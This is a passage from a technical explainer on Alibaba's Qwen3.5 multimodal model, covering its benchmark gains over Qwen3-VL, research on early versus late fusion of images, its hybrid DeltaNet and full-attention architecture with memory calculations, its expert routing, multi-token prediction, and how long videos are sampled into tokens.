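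Alibaba also saved memory with 8-bit arithmetic. During training, GPUs have to store each layer's output, called its activations, until they have calculated how to adjust the parameters. Developers commonly store each number in 16 bits. Alibaba used 8 bits for activations, for choosing experts and for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation. It reports that this cut activation memory by about 50% and sped up training by more than 10%. An 8-bit number can have only 256 values, which increases rounding error, so Alibaba monitored the training and kept 16 bits in the layers most sensitive to rounding. These savings apply to text as well as images.

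### Image scores against Qwen3-VL and rivals

Qwen3.5 scores higher than the largest Qwen3-VL on all the image benchmarks in Alibaba's launch table, but the size of the gain varies a great deal. These are some of the results, with no code interpreter for Qwen3.5:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gain | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision (visual puzzles) | 22.2 | 43.3 | 21.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 36.5 |
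| CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | 66.1 | 80.8 | 14.7 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 74.6 | 88.6 | 14.0 | 86.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) | 69.3 | 79.0 | 9.7 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| SimpleVQA (facts about pictured things) | 61.3 | 67.1 | 5.8 | 73.2 | 55.8 | 71.2 |
| V* (small details in large images) | 85.9 | 91.1 | 5.2 | 88.0 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
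| RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 81.3 | 83.9 | 2.6 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 81.0 |
| CC-OCR (reading text) | 81.5 | 82.0 | 0.5 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| EmbSpatialBench (spatial relations) | 84.3 | 84.5 | 0.2 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 77.4 |

Qwen3.5's gain over Qwen3-VL rises to 9.9 points on V* and 30.1 points on BabyVision when Qwen3.5 uses a code interpreter, though Qwen3-VL may not have had the same tool.

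Most of the large gains are on tests that need several steps of reasoning, such as MathVision and CharXiv, while gains are small on tests that mainly involve reading or recognising what is there. If better perception were the main cause, one would expect larger gains on CC-OCR and EmbSpatialBench, although Qwen3-VL already scored above 80 on both, which left less room to improve. BabyVision fits this pattern less well, because the Kimi team classes it as a test of perception and Qwen3.5 nearly doubled Qwen3-VL's score on it without tools.

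Qwen3.5 is roughly level with its rivals. It leads on MathVision and V* but trails Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU-Pro and factual knowledge. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less certain. Alibaba probably copied GPT-5.2's scores for MMMU, MMMU-Pro, SimpleVQA and OCRBench (another test of reading text) from the Kimi team, which had measured and published identical scores two weeks earlier. The Kimi team reports that GPT-5.2 returned no answer in about 10% of its vision tests, even after three retries, and that the team counted these failures as wrong answers. GPT-5.2's real scores are therefore probably higher, by an amount that depends on how the failures were spread across the benchmarks.

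The comparison with Qwen3-VL is more reliable. Alibaba's table doesn't specify which version of Qwen3-VL it used, but the scores for MMMU-Pro, MathVision, CharXiv and BabyVision match those that *Kimi K2.5* lists for the thinking version. Both Qwen models could therefore reason before answering. The medical results are an exception because, as with SLAKE, Alibaba's launch post and model card give different scores for Qwen3-VL on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about pictures from medical papers. The post gives 41.2 and the card gives 56.1, so Qwen3.5's score of 64.2 is an improvement of either 23 or about 8 points.

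### What else changed between the two models

In the model card, Alibaba credits early fusion with the improvement over Qwen3-VL, but almost everything else changed at the same time. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters instead of 235 billion, though fewer are active for each token, and most of its layers use a new attention design. It was also trained on more and better-filtered data, with far more reinforcement learning, which Alibaba considers the main source of the post-training gains.

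Image scores for the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, would help to separate these causes. However, all 18 benchmark results that Alibaba published for the base model are on text. It beats the base version of Qwen3-235B-A22B on 17 of them and ties on the other. On MMLU-Pro, for example, it scores 76.0, compared with 67.7. These results show that a model can train on images and still improve considerably on text, but they don't isolate the effect of early fusion either, because the two base models differ in size and data.

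The Kimi team's results suggest that reinforcement learning alone can produce gains of this size. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on text only, then applied reinforcement learning on visual tasks. In the published curves, scores rise by roughly 5 points on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MathVision. Qwen3.5's gains over Qwen3-VL on the same tests are 9.7 and 14.0. Qwen3-VL had already received some reinforcement learning, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but Kimi's results make it hard to attribute most of Qwen3.5's improvement to early fusion.

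The same training also seemed to help with text. K2.5's score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The team takes this as evidence that visual skills transfer to text. But it reports no comparison with an equal amount of extra reinforcement learning on text, which might have raised the scores as much or more.

### Experiments that change when images enter

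Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train several small models on the same data and vary only the point at which images enter training. The Kimi team ran one such experiment with three schedules. Visual tokens made up 10% of the total in each, so the later the images entered, the more densely the team had to pack them into the remaining training.

| Images enter | Visual share from then on | Vision knowledge | Vision reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
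|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| halfway | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| after 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

The earliest start was best on every measure except text reasoning, where it was 0.1 points behind. The largest difference between the first and last schedules was 4.8 points, on vision reasoning. The team doesn't give the size of these models or the variation between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The team didn't strictly follow the best schedule for K2.5, which started from a text model.

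Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, ran a similar experiment with a design closer to Qwen3.5's. They attached a pretrained SigLIP2 encoder to language models, giving total sizes of 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and trained them on 56 billion tokens of text and captioned images. They measured loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. These are some of the results for the larger model:

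| Images enter | Caption data from then on | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag (text) | MME (images) | GQA (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| after 16,000 steps | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 | 47.0% | 71.2% | 41.6% |
| after 24,000 steps | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7% | 70.9% | 41.6% |
| after 32,000 steps | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4% | 68.4% | 42.1% |

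Starting later made the models better at predicting captions and worse at predicting text. In the last row, an extreme case, the model had already used up its text and trained on captions alone, which ruined its language ability. Developers have good reason to avoid this, and Alibaba kept plain text in all of Qwen3-VL's later stages.

Liew and colleagues fitted a formula to such results. In simplified form, it is

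loss = L₀ + A·D^(−α) + C·N^(−η) ± S,

where D is the amount of useful training data, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters in the first three terms are constants. When the total amounts of text and captions are fixed, the first three terms are the same whatever the schedule. Only S changes, which is the shift caused by moving to data with a higher share of captions. It lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss, and it grows as the images become more concentrated.

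The benefit of late fusion for captions shrinks with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large gets half the benefit. The damage to text stays the same regardless of model size. In the experiment, the gap in caption loss between the earliest and latest start fell from 0.159 in the smaller model to 0.095 in the larger one, close to what the formula predicts. This favors early fusion in very large models, but Qwen3.5 has about 400 times as many parameters as the larger model in the experiment, so the pattern may not hold at that size.

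Early fusion protected text performance in both experiments, but the results for vision differed. The Kimi team found that it improved visual scores, while Liew and colleagues found no consistent effect on visual benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, their models that started after 16,000 and 24,000 steps scored slightly higher than the earliest one on MME and GQA. The training data may explain part of the difference. Liew and colleagues used short captions from the web, whereas the Kimi team's data for K2.5 also included documents, diagrams, video and screenshots. Liew and colleagues also tested their models differently, having them choose between statements about an image instead of answering questions.

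Han and colleagues report a much stronger effect on vision. They trained models of 2.3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and introduced images after 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text. Most visual scores fell steadily as the images came later, while the benefit to text was small and levelled off. However, once images were introduced, the mixture was always half text and half visual data, so the model that started on images first saw about 500 billion visual tokens and the one that started last saw only 100 billion. Part of the decline, perhaps most of it, could come from having less visual data rather than from the timing.

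A second experiment in the same study avoids this problem. Every model trained on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data, after training on different amounts of text. The more text a model had seen first, the less its text tokens attended to the image tokens, and the weaker the signals were in the part of the network reserved for images. Han and colleagues call this "vision laziness": a model with strong language skills can often guess an answer from the wording of a question, so training gives it less pressure to learn from the picture. Late fusion could plausibly harm vision this way, but less attention to an image doesn't always mean worse answers. Their models also learned to generate images, which Qwen3.5 cannot do.

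The mixture of data may matter as much as the timing. In another set of 1-trillion-token runs, Han and colleagues raised the share of text from 10% to 70% and split the rest equally between data for understanding images and data for generating them. The average score on visual understanding rose from 32.7 to 38.1, even though the share of image-understanding data fell from 45% to 15%. At 90% text, the score fell to 35.8. Since Alibaba hasn't published Qwen3.5's mixture, outsiders cannot tell how much of its improvement came from a better balance.

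*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), a well-known study from Apple, mostly addresses a related but different question, which is whether a model needs a vision encoder. It covers 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters. Its "early-fusion" models have no vision encoder and take in patches of pixels almost directly. Its "late-fusion" models have an encoder, but all their parts train together from scratch. Qwen3.5 is a late-fusion model by that definition. The two designs performed about equally. For both, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.049), where C is computing power, and after fine-tuning, models of about 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% without an encoder and 46.8% with one. Alibaba's decision to keep an encoder therefore probably had little effect on quality, although the models without one trained faster and used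 less memory.

In an experiment relevant to Qwen3.5, Shukor and colleagues at Apple compared a model trained on images and text from scratch with one that started from a text model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data, but needed up to 1 trillion to catch up on text and on documents with pictures. Late fusion therefore lets a company that already has a good text model get a capable vision-language model with less additional training. But if the company is about to train a new language model anyway, as Alibaba was, including images from the start saves a separate stage later.

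Shukor and colleagues also found that a mixture of experts suits joint training. Models with eight experts per layer averaged 48.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 47.6% for similar models without experts. Some experts learned to process mainly images and others mainly text, especially in the first and last layers, without being assigned these roles. The 512 experts in each layer of Qwen3.5 may specialize in a similar way, which would reduce the competition between images and text.

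The finished Qwen3.5's text scores are consistent with joint training having harmed its text ability slightly or not at all. It trails Qwen3-Max-Thinking, an earlier Alibaba model with more than a trillion parameters, by 2 to 3 points on all five of Alibaba's reasoning tests, which cover competition mathematics and programming, but leads on three of four knowledge tests. This is a good result for a model less than half the size. The clearest controlled evidence that early fusion helps vision comes from the Kimi team, which found an improvement of 1.6 to 4.8 points over starting vision training late. If the effect on Qwen3.5 was similar, early fusion would account for a useful part of its improvement over Qwen3-VL, but less than half of the gain on tests such as MathVision and CharXiv.

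## February 2026: the attention design that makes long inputs affordable

Qwen3.5 also differs from Qwen3-VL in that three quarters of its layers do not compare each token with every earlier token. The design comes from Qwen3-Next, a text model with 80 billion parameters that Alibaba released in September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* contains most of the company's published explanation for the design. It helps with any long input, especially video, which produces many tokens.

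### Why full attention is costly for video

In a full-attention layer, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The layer scores each token's query against the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to average the values. In "What animal is on the candy?", for example, the query for "animal" might match the keys of the visual tokens that show the candy, so their values would dominate the average.

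The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input length. A video that fills the open model's context window of 262,144 tokens has 218 times as many tokens as the photograph of the sweets, but needs almost 48,000 times as many comparisons in each layer.

Memory is the other problem. The software saves each token's keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token of the answer. The cache grows with each token, and the GPU has to read all of it to produce the next token. According to *SPHERICAL KV* (2026), this reading usually limits speed more than arithmetic does once the input exceeds a few thousand tokens.

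### Three layers with a fixed store, then one with full attention

Qwen's model card describes the 60 layers as 15 identical groups of four. Each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer.

A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps no list of earlier tokens. It has a store of fixed size, a matrix S, which it updates with each token. The update rule comes from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*:

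Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − bₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + bₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

The layer's output for token t is Sₜqₜ. The terms are:

- kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the token's key, value and query. Keys and queries have length 1.
- vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix that links the value to the key, so that multiplying it by the key gives back the value.
- bₜ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the update. The term (I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ) erases that fraction of whatever the store held under this key, and bₜvₜkₜᵀ writes the same fraction of the new value.
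- aₜ, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the old store that survives. At 1 nothing fades, and near 0 the layer clears almost everything.

The layer calculates aₜ and bₜ from the token's vector, so the model can learn, for instance, to clear the store when a video cuts to a new scene.

Suppose a layer with a two-by-two store processes a video of a room. The door has the key (1, 0), the lamp has the key (0, 1), and the store starts at zero.

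| Event | a | b | Key | Value | Reading for the door | Reading for the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| store "door open" | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 0) |
| store "lamp on" | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (1, 4) | (0, 5) |
| overwrite with "door closed" | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| fade | 0.5 | 0 | any | any | (2.5, 0) | (0, 2.5) |

Before the door closes, the rows of the store are (1, 0) and (4, 5). The erasing term sets the first column to zero, which leaves (0, 0) and (0, 5). The writing term then puts the new value in the first column, giving (5, 0) and (0, 5). The lamp's entry doesn't change. Without the erasing term, the layer would add the new value to the old one, and the reading for the door would be (6, 4), a mixture of open and closed. With the erasing term and b = 0.5, the reading would be (3, 2), halfway between the old and new values.

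As the last row shows, a single number fades the whole store, so the layer cannot fade the door and keep the lamp. Kimi Delta Attention, a variant from Moonshot AI, could do this because it has a separate fading rate for each row of its store. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching to this variant in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters raised scores by 5 points on MMLU-Pro and by about 2 to 6 points on mathematics. Another limitation is that the original rule uses b as the strength of both erasing and writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives each its own strength.

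The real stores are much larger. Each DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5 has 64 of them, each with 128 by 128 numbers and its own a and b.

### Memory and arithmetic at full length

The model card lists enough dimensions to work out the memory. A full-attention layer has two key-value heads (sets of keys and values), each with a key and a value of 256 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the 15 full-attention layers need

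15 × 2 × (256 + 256) × 2 = 30,720 bytes per token.

The 45 DeltaNet layers need

45 × 64 × 128 × 128 × 2 ≈ 94 million bytes,

whatever the length of the input. The last column below is for an imaginary Qwen3.5 with full attention in all 60 layers and the same two key-value heads.

| Input | 15 full-attention layers | 45 DeltaNet layers | Total | 60 full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 tokens (the photograph) | 0.04 GB | 0.09 GB | 0.13 GB | 0.15 GB |
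| 32,768 tokens | 1.0 GB | 0.09 GB | 1.1 GB | 4.0 GB |
| 262,144 tokens | 8.1 GB | 0.09 GB | 8.1 GB | 32.2 GB |
| 1,010,000 tokens | 31.0 GB | 0.09 GB | 31.1 GB | 124.1 GB |

The design saves almost no memory for one photograph, because the fixed stores use as much memory as the keys and values of 1,024 tokens would in the same 45 layers. For long inputs it cuts memory use to about a quarter, so a server with 300 gigabytes free after loading the weights could in principle hold 36 full-length inputs at once instead of 9.

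Besides using the hybrid stack, the model saves memory by sharing keys and values. Each full-attention layer has 32 sets of queries but only two sets of keys and values. If each set of queries had its own keys and values, the 15 layers would need 129 gigabytes at full length instead of 8.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the number of arithmetic operations per token. By these formulas, with Qwen3.5's dimensions and a full context window, a full-attention layer performs about 4.3 billion operations per token and a DeltaNet layer about 8.4 million, a factor of 512.

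Long inputs still require a lot of computation. At full length, comparing tokens takes about 64 billion operations per token in the 15 remaining full-attention layers, while applying the 17 billion active parameters takes about 34 billion. If all 60 layers used full attention, the comparisons would take 258 billion. The hybrid design therefore cuts the total arithmetic for a full-length input to roughly a third, but comparisons between tokens still account for most of it.

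The two kinds of layer also complicate the software, because it has to manage both a growing cache and fixed-size stores. vLLM (2025), a popular program for running language models, solved this by dividing GPU memory into blocks of a size that suits both.

### What the fixed store loses and full attention can recover

A store with two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular keys. Suppose a cat enters the room after the door closes, and its key is (0.6, 0.8) and its value is (8, 9). With a and b both at 1, the cat's reading is correct, but the door's changes from (5, 0) to (8, 3) and the lamp's from (0, 5) to (4, 9). Yang and colleagues call this a memory collision. Each of Qwen3.5's stores has room for 128 perpendicular keys, and each of 45 layers has 64 stores, but an input can have 262,144 tokens.

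The researchers trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, then hid a number in a long essay and asked the models for it. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers found the number 92.2% of the time in essays of 4,000 tokens but only 29.6% of the time in essays of 8,000. When the hidden item was a long identification code, its accuracy fell from 84.2% at 2,000 tokens to 27.6% at 4,000. On six retrieval tasks with real text, the same model averaged 30.6%, compared with 37.0% for a full-attention model and 39.0% for a hybrid that added attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens. The texts in these six tasks were at most 2,000 tokens long, so the hybrid's attention layers covered all of each text.

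Full-attention layers help because they keep separate keys and values for every token. If a DeltaNet store has lost a licence plate number from the tenth minute of a video, a full-attention layer can still retrieve it from the cache, as long as the visual tokens captured it.

To test how many full-attention layers a model needs, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained 72 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some were hybrids with between 3 and 24 fixed-store layers for each full-attention layer, and others had only one kind of layer. General language scores hardly changed with the ratio. Scores on a set of recall tests were nearly twice as high at 3 to 1 as at 24 to 1, and at 3 to 1 most designs came close to a full-attention model or beat it. The researchers describe recall as levelling off at about 3 to 1, but they tested no hybrids with a higher share of full attention, so 2 to 1 or 1 to 1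 might be better still. They also used inputs of only 4,096 tokens.

Alibaba Cloud reports that a 3-to-1 mix consistently beat either kind of layer alone in its experiments, but it did not publish the scores. Moonshot AI chose the same ratio for its Kimi Linear model after similar tests, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

The two kinds of layer don't divide neatly into one that summarises and one that looks things up. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave smaller Qwen3.5 models a list of eight word pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the partner of one word. When they read the 9-billion-parameter model's answer from an earlier layer, accuracy was no better than chance until they included one particular full-attention layer. Including it closed two thirds of the gap between chance and the whole model's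 accuracy.

They next ran a prompt that asked about a different word, took the output of the three DeltaNet layers just before the full-attention layer, and inserted it into the original run. The model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases, so the DeltaNet layers had determined what the full-attention layer looked up.

The smaller, 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Zeng and colleagues tested spread this work over several groups of DeltaNet layers. Removing those layers' contribution cut its accuracy to 34%. The same kind of change did no harm in a 27-billion-parameter model without experts, so it is hard to predict how much the 397-billion-parameter model depends on these layers. The task was also as easy as a needle test, because the question included the word to look up. Full attention can't retrieve a film scene if the query doesn't match it.

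In Hugging Face's code, only the full-attention layers receive MRoPE's time, height and width coordinates. The DeltaNet layers process visual tokens in order, like words, and their update rule doesn't mark a token as a neighbour of the one directly below it in the image or frame. These layers can still use spatial information that the vision encoder or an earlier full-attention layer has put into the vectors.

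Even the full-attention layers rotate only 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key. These 64 numbers form 32 pairs, of which 11 encode position in time, 11 encode height and 10 encode width. Alibaba Cloud reports that rotating only a quarter of the numbers helps the model handle inputs longer than those it was trained on.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that mixing the two kinds of layer makes a few numbers in certain tokens' vectors far larger than the rest just before each full-attention layer. In small Gated DeltaNet hybrids, deleting the four largest values before each of these layers lowered average accuracy by 22% to 64%, so the models rely on them. Alibaba had added a gate to the output of its full-attention layers, which it said helps eliminate such extreme values. Su and colleagues found that this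 kind of gate makes them much smaller but doesn't remove them, and they still appear in Qwen3.5.

Alibaba's own long-document scores show no sign that the hybrid design badly weakened recall at full size. Qwen3.5 ties the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 68.7 on AA-LCR and beats it 63.2 to 60.6 on LongBench v2. Gemini 3 Pro scores higher on both, at 70.7 and 68.2. However, these tests use only text, and the models differ in much more than attention.

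### 512 experts, eleven at a time

In each layer's mixture of experts, a small network called the router scores all 512 experts based on each token's vector and selects the ten with the highest scores. The layer combines their outputs with that of the shared expert, which every token uses. The earlier Qwen3 models used 8 of 128 experts for each token and had no shared expert.

An expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 1,024 numbers, or about 12.6 million parameters. The totals are therefore

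- all experts: 60 × 513 × 12.6 million ≈ 387 billion;
- experts active for one token: 60 × 11 × 12.6 million ≈ 8.3 billion.

Experts make up about 98% of Qwen3.5's parameters but only about half of the 17 billion active ones. Most of the other active parameters are in the attention and DeltaNet layers.

Alibaba Cloud chose so many experts because, in its experiments, training loss fell steadily as it added experts while keeping the number active for each token the same. This works only if training spreads tokens over the experts. Otherwise the router may favour a few experts early on, and these then get most of the training and become even more likely to be chosen. Alibaba balances the load during training and sets the router's starting values so that every expert is equally likely to be chosen at first.

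The design always saves arithmetic, but it saves less memory traffic when a server is busy. Each token uses only ten of the 512 routed experts in each layer, but different tokens use different ones. If the choices were random, 100 users each generating one token would together need about 86% of the experts, so the GPUs would still have to read most of the weights, although the 100 tokens would share that reading.

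### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally runs once for each token it writes. Qwen3.5 has an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead, a technique called multi-token prediction. The main model then checks all the predictions in a single run, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and supplies the next token itself. Because of this check, the answers should be as good as without the module.

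This saves time because the GPU can check several tokens in little more than the time it takes to read the weights and cache once. Qwen's example commands use two guesses with vLLM and three with SGLang, a similar program. If each guess had an 80% chance of being right, two guesses would give an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 tokens per run.

A second guess builds on the first, which may be wrong, so errors can accumulate. Alibaba therefore trained the module to make several guesses in a row, as it does in use, so that more of the later ones would be accepted. The company calls the acceptance rate high but gives no figure. Rejected guesses are also harder to undo in DeltaNet layers than in full-attention layers. With full attention, the software can delete a rejected token's keys and values from the cache. A DeltaNet store has already mixed the token in, so the software needs an earlier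 copy of the store.

### Reported speeds

Alibaba Cloud compares Qwen3.5's decoding throughput, the rate at which it generates tokens, with that of two earlier models:

| Context length | Compared with Qwen3-Max | Compared with Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 8.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 256,000 tokens | 19.0 times | 7.2 times |

Some of Qwen3-Max's disadvantage comes from its much larger size. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a fairer comparison, with 22 billion active parameters to Qwen3.5's 17 billion. Qwen3.5's advantage over both models roughly doubles at the longer length. This is good evidence that the attention design helps, because the experts and multi-token prediction should help by similar factors at both lengths.

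The post doesn't specify the hardware, the number of simultaneous requests or whether multi-token prediction was on. A single user would probably see a smaller gain. To generate one token at full length without multi-token prediction, the GPUs have to read about 34 gigabytes of active weights and 8 gigabytes of cache. With full attention in all 60 layers, they would read the same amount of weights but 32 gigabytes of cache. The hybrid stack alone would make the model at most about 1.6 times as fast for one user, and most of the benefit comes from serving many long inputs at once.

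These figures also leave out the time spent processing the input. That time matters a lot for video, where a question may come with 200,000 visual tokens and need only a short answer. Alibaba has not published input-processing times for Qwen3.5. It reports that Qwen3-Next processes inputs of more than 32,000 tokens over 10 times as fast as Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-32B also uses more than 10 times as many parameters for each token, which could account for most of the difference.

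## How Qwen3.5 reads a two-hour video

A two-hour high-definition film, at 24 frames per second and 1,920 by 1,080 pixels per frame, has 172,800 frames and about 358 billion pixels. The open model's context window of 262,144 tokens would hold about 11 seconds of it at full quality. The software therefore has to discard almost all of the film before the model processes it. Three settings determine what is left: the number of frames sampled per second, the maximum number of frames in total, and the maximum number of pixels across those frames.

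### From film to tokens

By default, Qwen3.5 samples two frames per second. For videos of an hour or more, Qwen recommends raising the pixel limit to 469,762,048. The steps below use both values and assume no cap on the number of frames. Steps 1 to 4 follow the video code that Hugging Face (2025) published for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3.5 appears to use the same code, because Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-9B / video_preprocessor_config.json*, a copy of the settings for one of the smaller models, lists that code as the video processor.

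1. The software keeps every twelfth frame, which leaves 14,400.
2. It shrinks the frames. The pixel limit covers all of them together, so each can have about 32,600 pixels, or roughly 240 by 136 in widescreen. The code then rounds each side down to a multiple of 32, which gives 224 by 128.
3. It groups the frames into 7,200 pairs, one for each second of film.
4. It cuts each pair into a grid of 14 by 8 patches. A patch holds the same 16-by-16-pixel square from both frames in three colours, or 1,536 numbers.
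5. The vision encoder processes the 112 patches and merges each two-by-two block, so a pair becomes 28 visual tokens and the film becomes 201,600.
6. The software writes the time before each pair, as it does for Qwen3-VL.
7. The language model processes the whole sequence with the user's question, writes out its reasoning and then answers. In one example from Qwen's *Analyze images and videos*, a guide to the hosted models, the answer is a list of events with a start and end time for each.

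At 2,048 pixels per visual token, the recommended limit corresponds to 229,376 tokens. That allows about 32 tokens per pair of frames, which the rounding in step 2 reduces to 28. In the original film, each token covers about 274 by 270 pixels at two moments half a second apart. In a wide shot, that area could contain several faces.

Qwen3-VL received much more detail in its two-hour needle test, which used about a million tokens, or 140 per second of film. Each frame had roughly ten times as many pixels as the 224-by-128 frames here. Qwen3-VL's score of 99.5% is therefore weak evidence for how Qwen3.5 would do on a two-hour film in its native window.

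### What fits in the native window

If the video uses its whole allowance of 229,376 tokens, 32,768 remain for everything else. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for the model's output on most queries, which leaves no tokens for the question or the timestamps.

Alibaba has not published how many tokens each timestamp takes, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* shows the format, a number and the word "seconds" in angle brackets. If the vocabulary splits numbers into single digits, as in earlier Qwen models, "3600.5 seconds" with its brackets takes nine tokens. At that length, 7,200 timestamps would take up 64,800 tokens, almost a third as many as the pictures. The film and its timestamps would then total 266,400 tokens, slightly more than the native window, even before the user's question is added. To leave room for an answer of the recommended length, each timestamp would have to take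 fewer than four tokens.

A two-hour film at the default rate and the recommended limit therefore almost certainly doesn't fit in the native window with a full-length answer. The simplest fix is to sample fewer frames, which also makes each frame sharper because the total pixels are divided among fewer frames. The table applies the code's rounding to a widescreen film and assumes nine tokens per timestamp.

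| Frames per second | Time between frames | Frame size | Visual tokens | Timestamp tokens | Left in the native window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | 224 × 128 | 201,600 | 64,800 | none (4,256 too many) |
| 1 | 1 second | 320 × 160 | 180,000 | 32,400 | 49,744 |
| 0.5 | 2 seconds | 480 × 256 | 216,000 | 16,200 | 29,944 |
| 0.25 | 4 seconds | 672 × 352 | 207,900 | 8,100 | 46,144 |
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 1,056 × 576 | 213,840 | 3,240 | 45,064 |

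Rounding wastes more of the allowance at some frame rates than at others. At one frame per second, the height falls just short of 192 pixels and rounds down to 160, which wastes about a fifth of the allowance and squashes the picture slightly.

Another drawback of sampling fewer frames is that more of the frame pairs span a cut. If the film cuts to a new shot every five seconds, sampling two frames per second puts the frames in a pair half a second apart, so about 10% of pairs contain a cut. At one frame every four seconds, about 80% do. Each visual token from such a pair represents parts of two unrelated pictures in a single vector, so some of the extra detail in the sharper frames may be lost.

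As a compromise, the Qwen3-VL team capped videos at 2,048 frames in its benchmarks. With the same limit of 224k video tokens, a two-hour film would have frames of about 640 by 360 pixels.

### What the released settings do

The released default settings allow far less than this. Qwen says it set the pixel limit conservatively to keep text and image processing efficient. In the 9-billion-parameter model's settings, the limit is 25,165,824 pixels, or 12,288 tokens. Hugging Face's *zen4-max / video_preprocessor_config.json*, from a modified version of the 35-billion-parameter model, has the same limit, so the 397-billion-parameter model probably does too.

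Hugging Face's code also has a default cap of 768 frames, and the 9-billion-parameter model's settings don't override it. For a two-hour film, that means one frame every 9.4 seconds. The two limits interact, as these four cases show:

| Pixel limit | Frame cap | Frames | Frame size | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| released | 768 | 768 | 224 × 128 | 10,752 |
| recommended | 768 | 768 | 1,024 × 576 | 221,184 |
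| released | none | 14,400 | 32 × 32 | 7,200 |
| recommended | none | 14,400 | 224 × 128 | 201,600 |

With the released settings, the model receives a small number of small frames, which fill only about 4% of its context window. Removing only the cap on the number of frames would make the input much worse, because the code would shrink every frame to the size of a small icon and the model would get one token per second of video.

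Qwen says the higher pixel limit is meant to allow more frames per second in hour-long videos, but in Hugging Face's code, raising the limit only makes the 768 frames sharper. To get more frames, the user also has to raise the cap or request a specific number of frames, which makes the sampling function ignore the cap. The code for Qwen3-VL in vLLM allows up to 24,576 frames per video, enough for almost three and a half hours at two frames per second. Qwen's instructions for changing the sampling rate in a request also apply only to vLLM. Different programs can therefore give the same model very different versions of a film, so results on long-video tests are hard to interpret without these settings.

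### Extending the open model to a million tokens

A method called YaRN extends the open model's context window to 1,010,000 tokens by slowing some of the rotations that encode position in the full-attention layers.

With Qwen's settings, the slowest pair of numbers takes about 38 million positions to make a full turn, so it turns only 2.5 degrees over the native window. At position 1,010,000 it would reach 9.6 degrees, an angle that presumably never occurred in training. YaRN slows this pair by a factor of four, which brings the angle back to 2.4 degrees. It doesn't change the fastest pairs, because they already go through every angle many times within the native window. It slows the pairs in between by a factor of less than four.

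However, the common open-source programs apply the same factor to every input, even short ones. For the slowest pairs, two tokens 1,000 positions apart then look only 250 apart, which doesn't match what the model learned. Qwen therefore advises against using YaRN on short inputs. For long ones, it recommends a factor no larger than necessary, such as 2 for inputs of about 524,288 tokens.

To get sharper frames from a film, the user has to raise the recommended pixel limit as well as use YaRN, because that limit caps the video at 229,376 tokens. With a limit of 1.84 billion pixels, or 900,000 tokens, a two-hour film at one frame per second would have frames of 672 by 352 pixels. It would take up about 864,000 tokens with its timestamps, and the full-attention layers would need about 27 gigabytes to store their keys and values. This is close to the conditions of Qwen3-VL's needle test.

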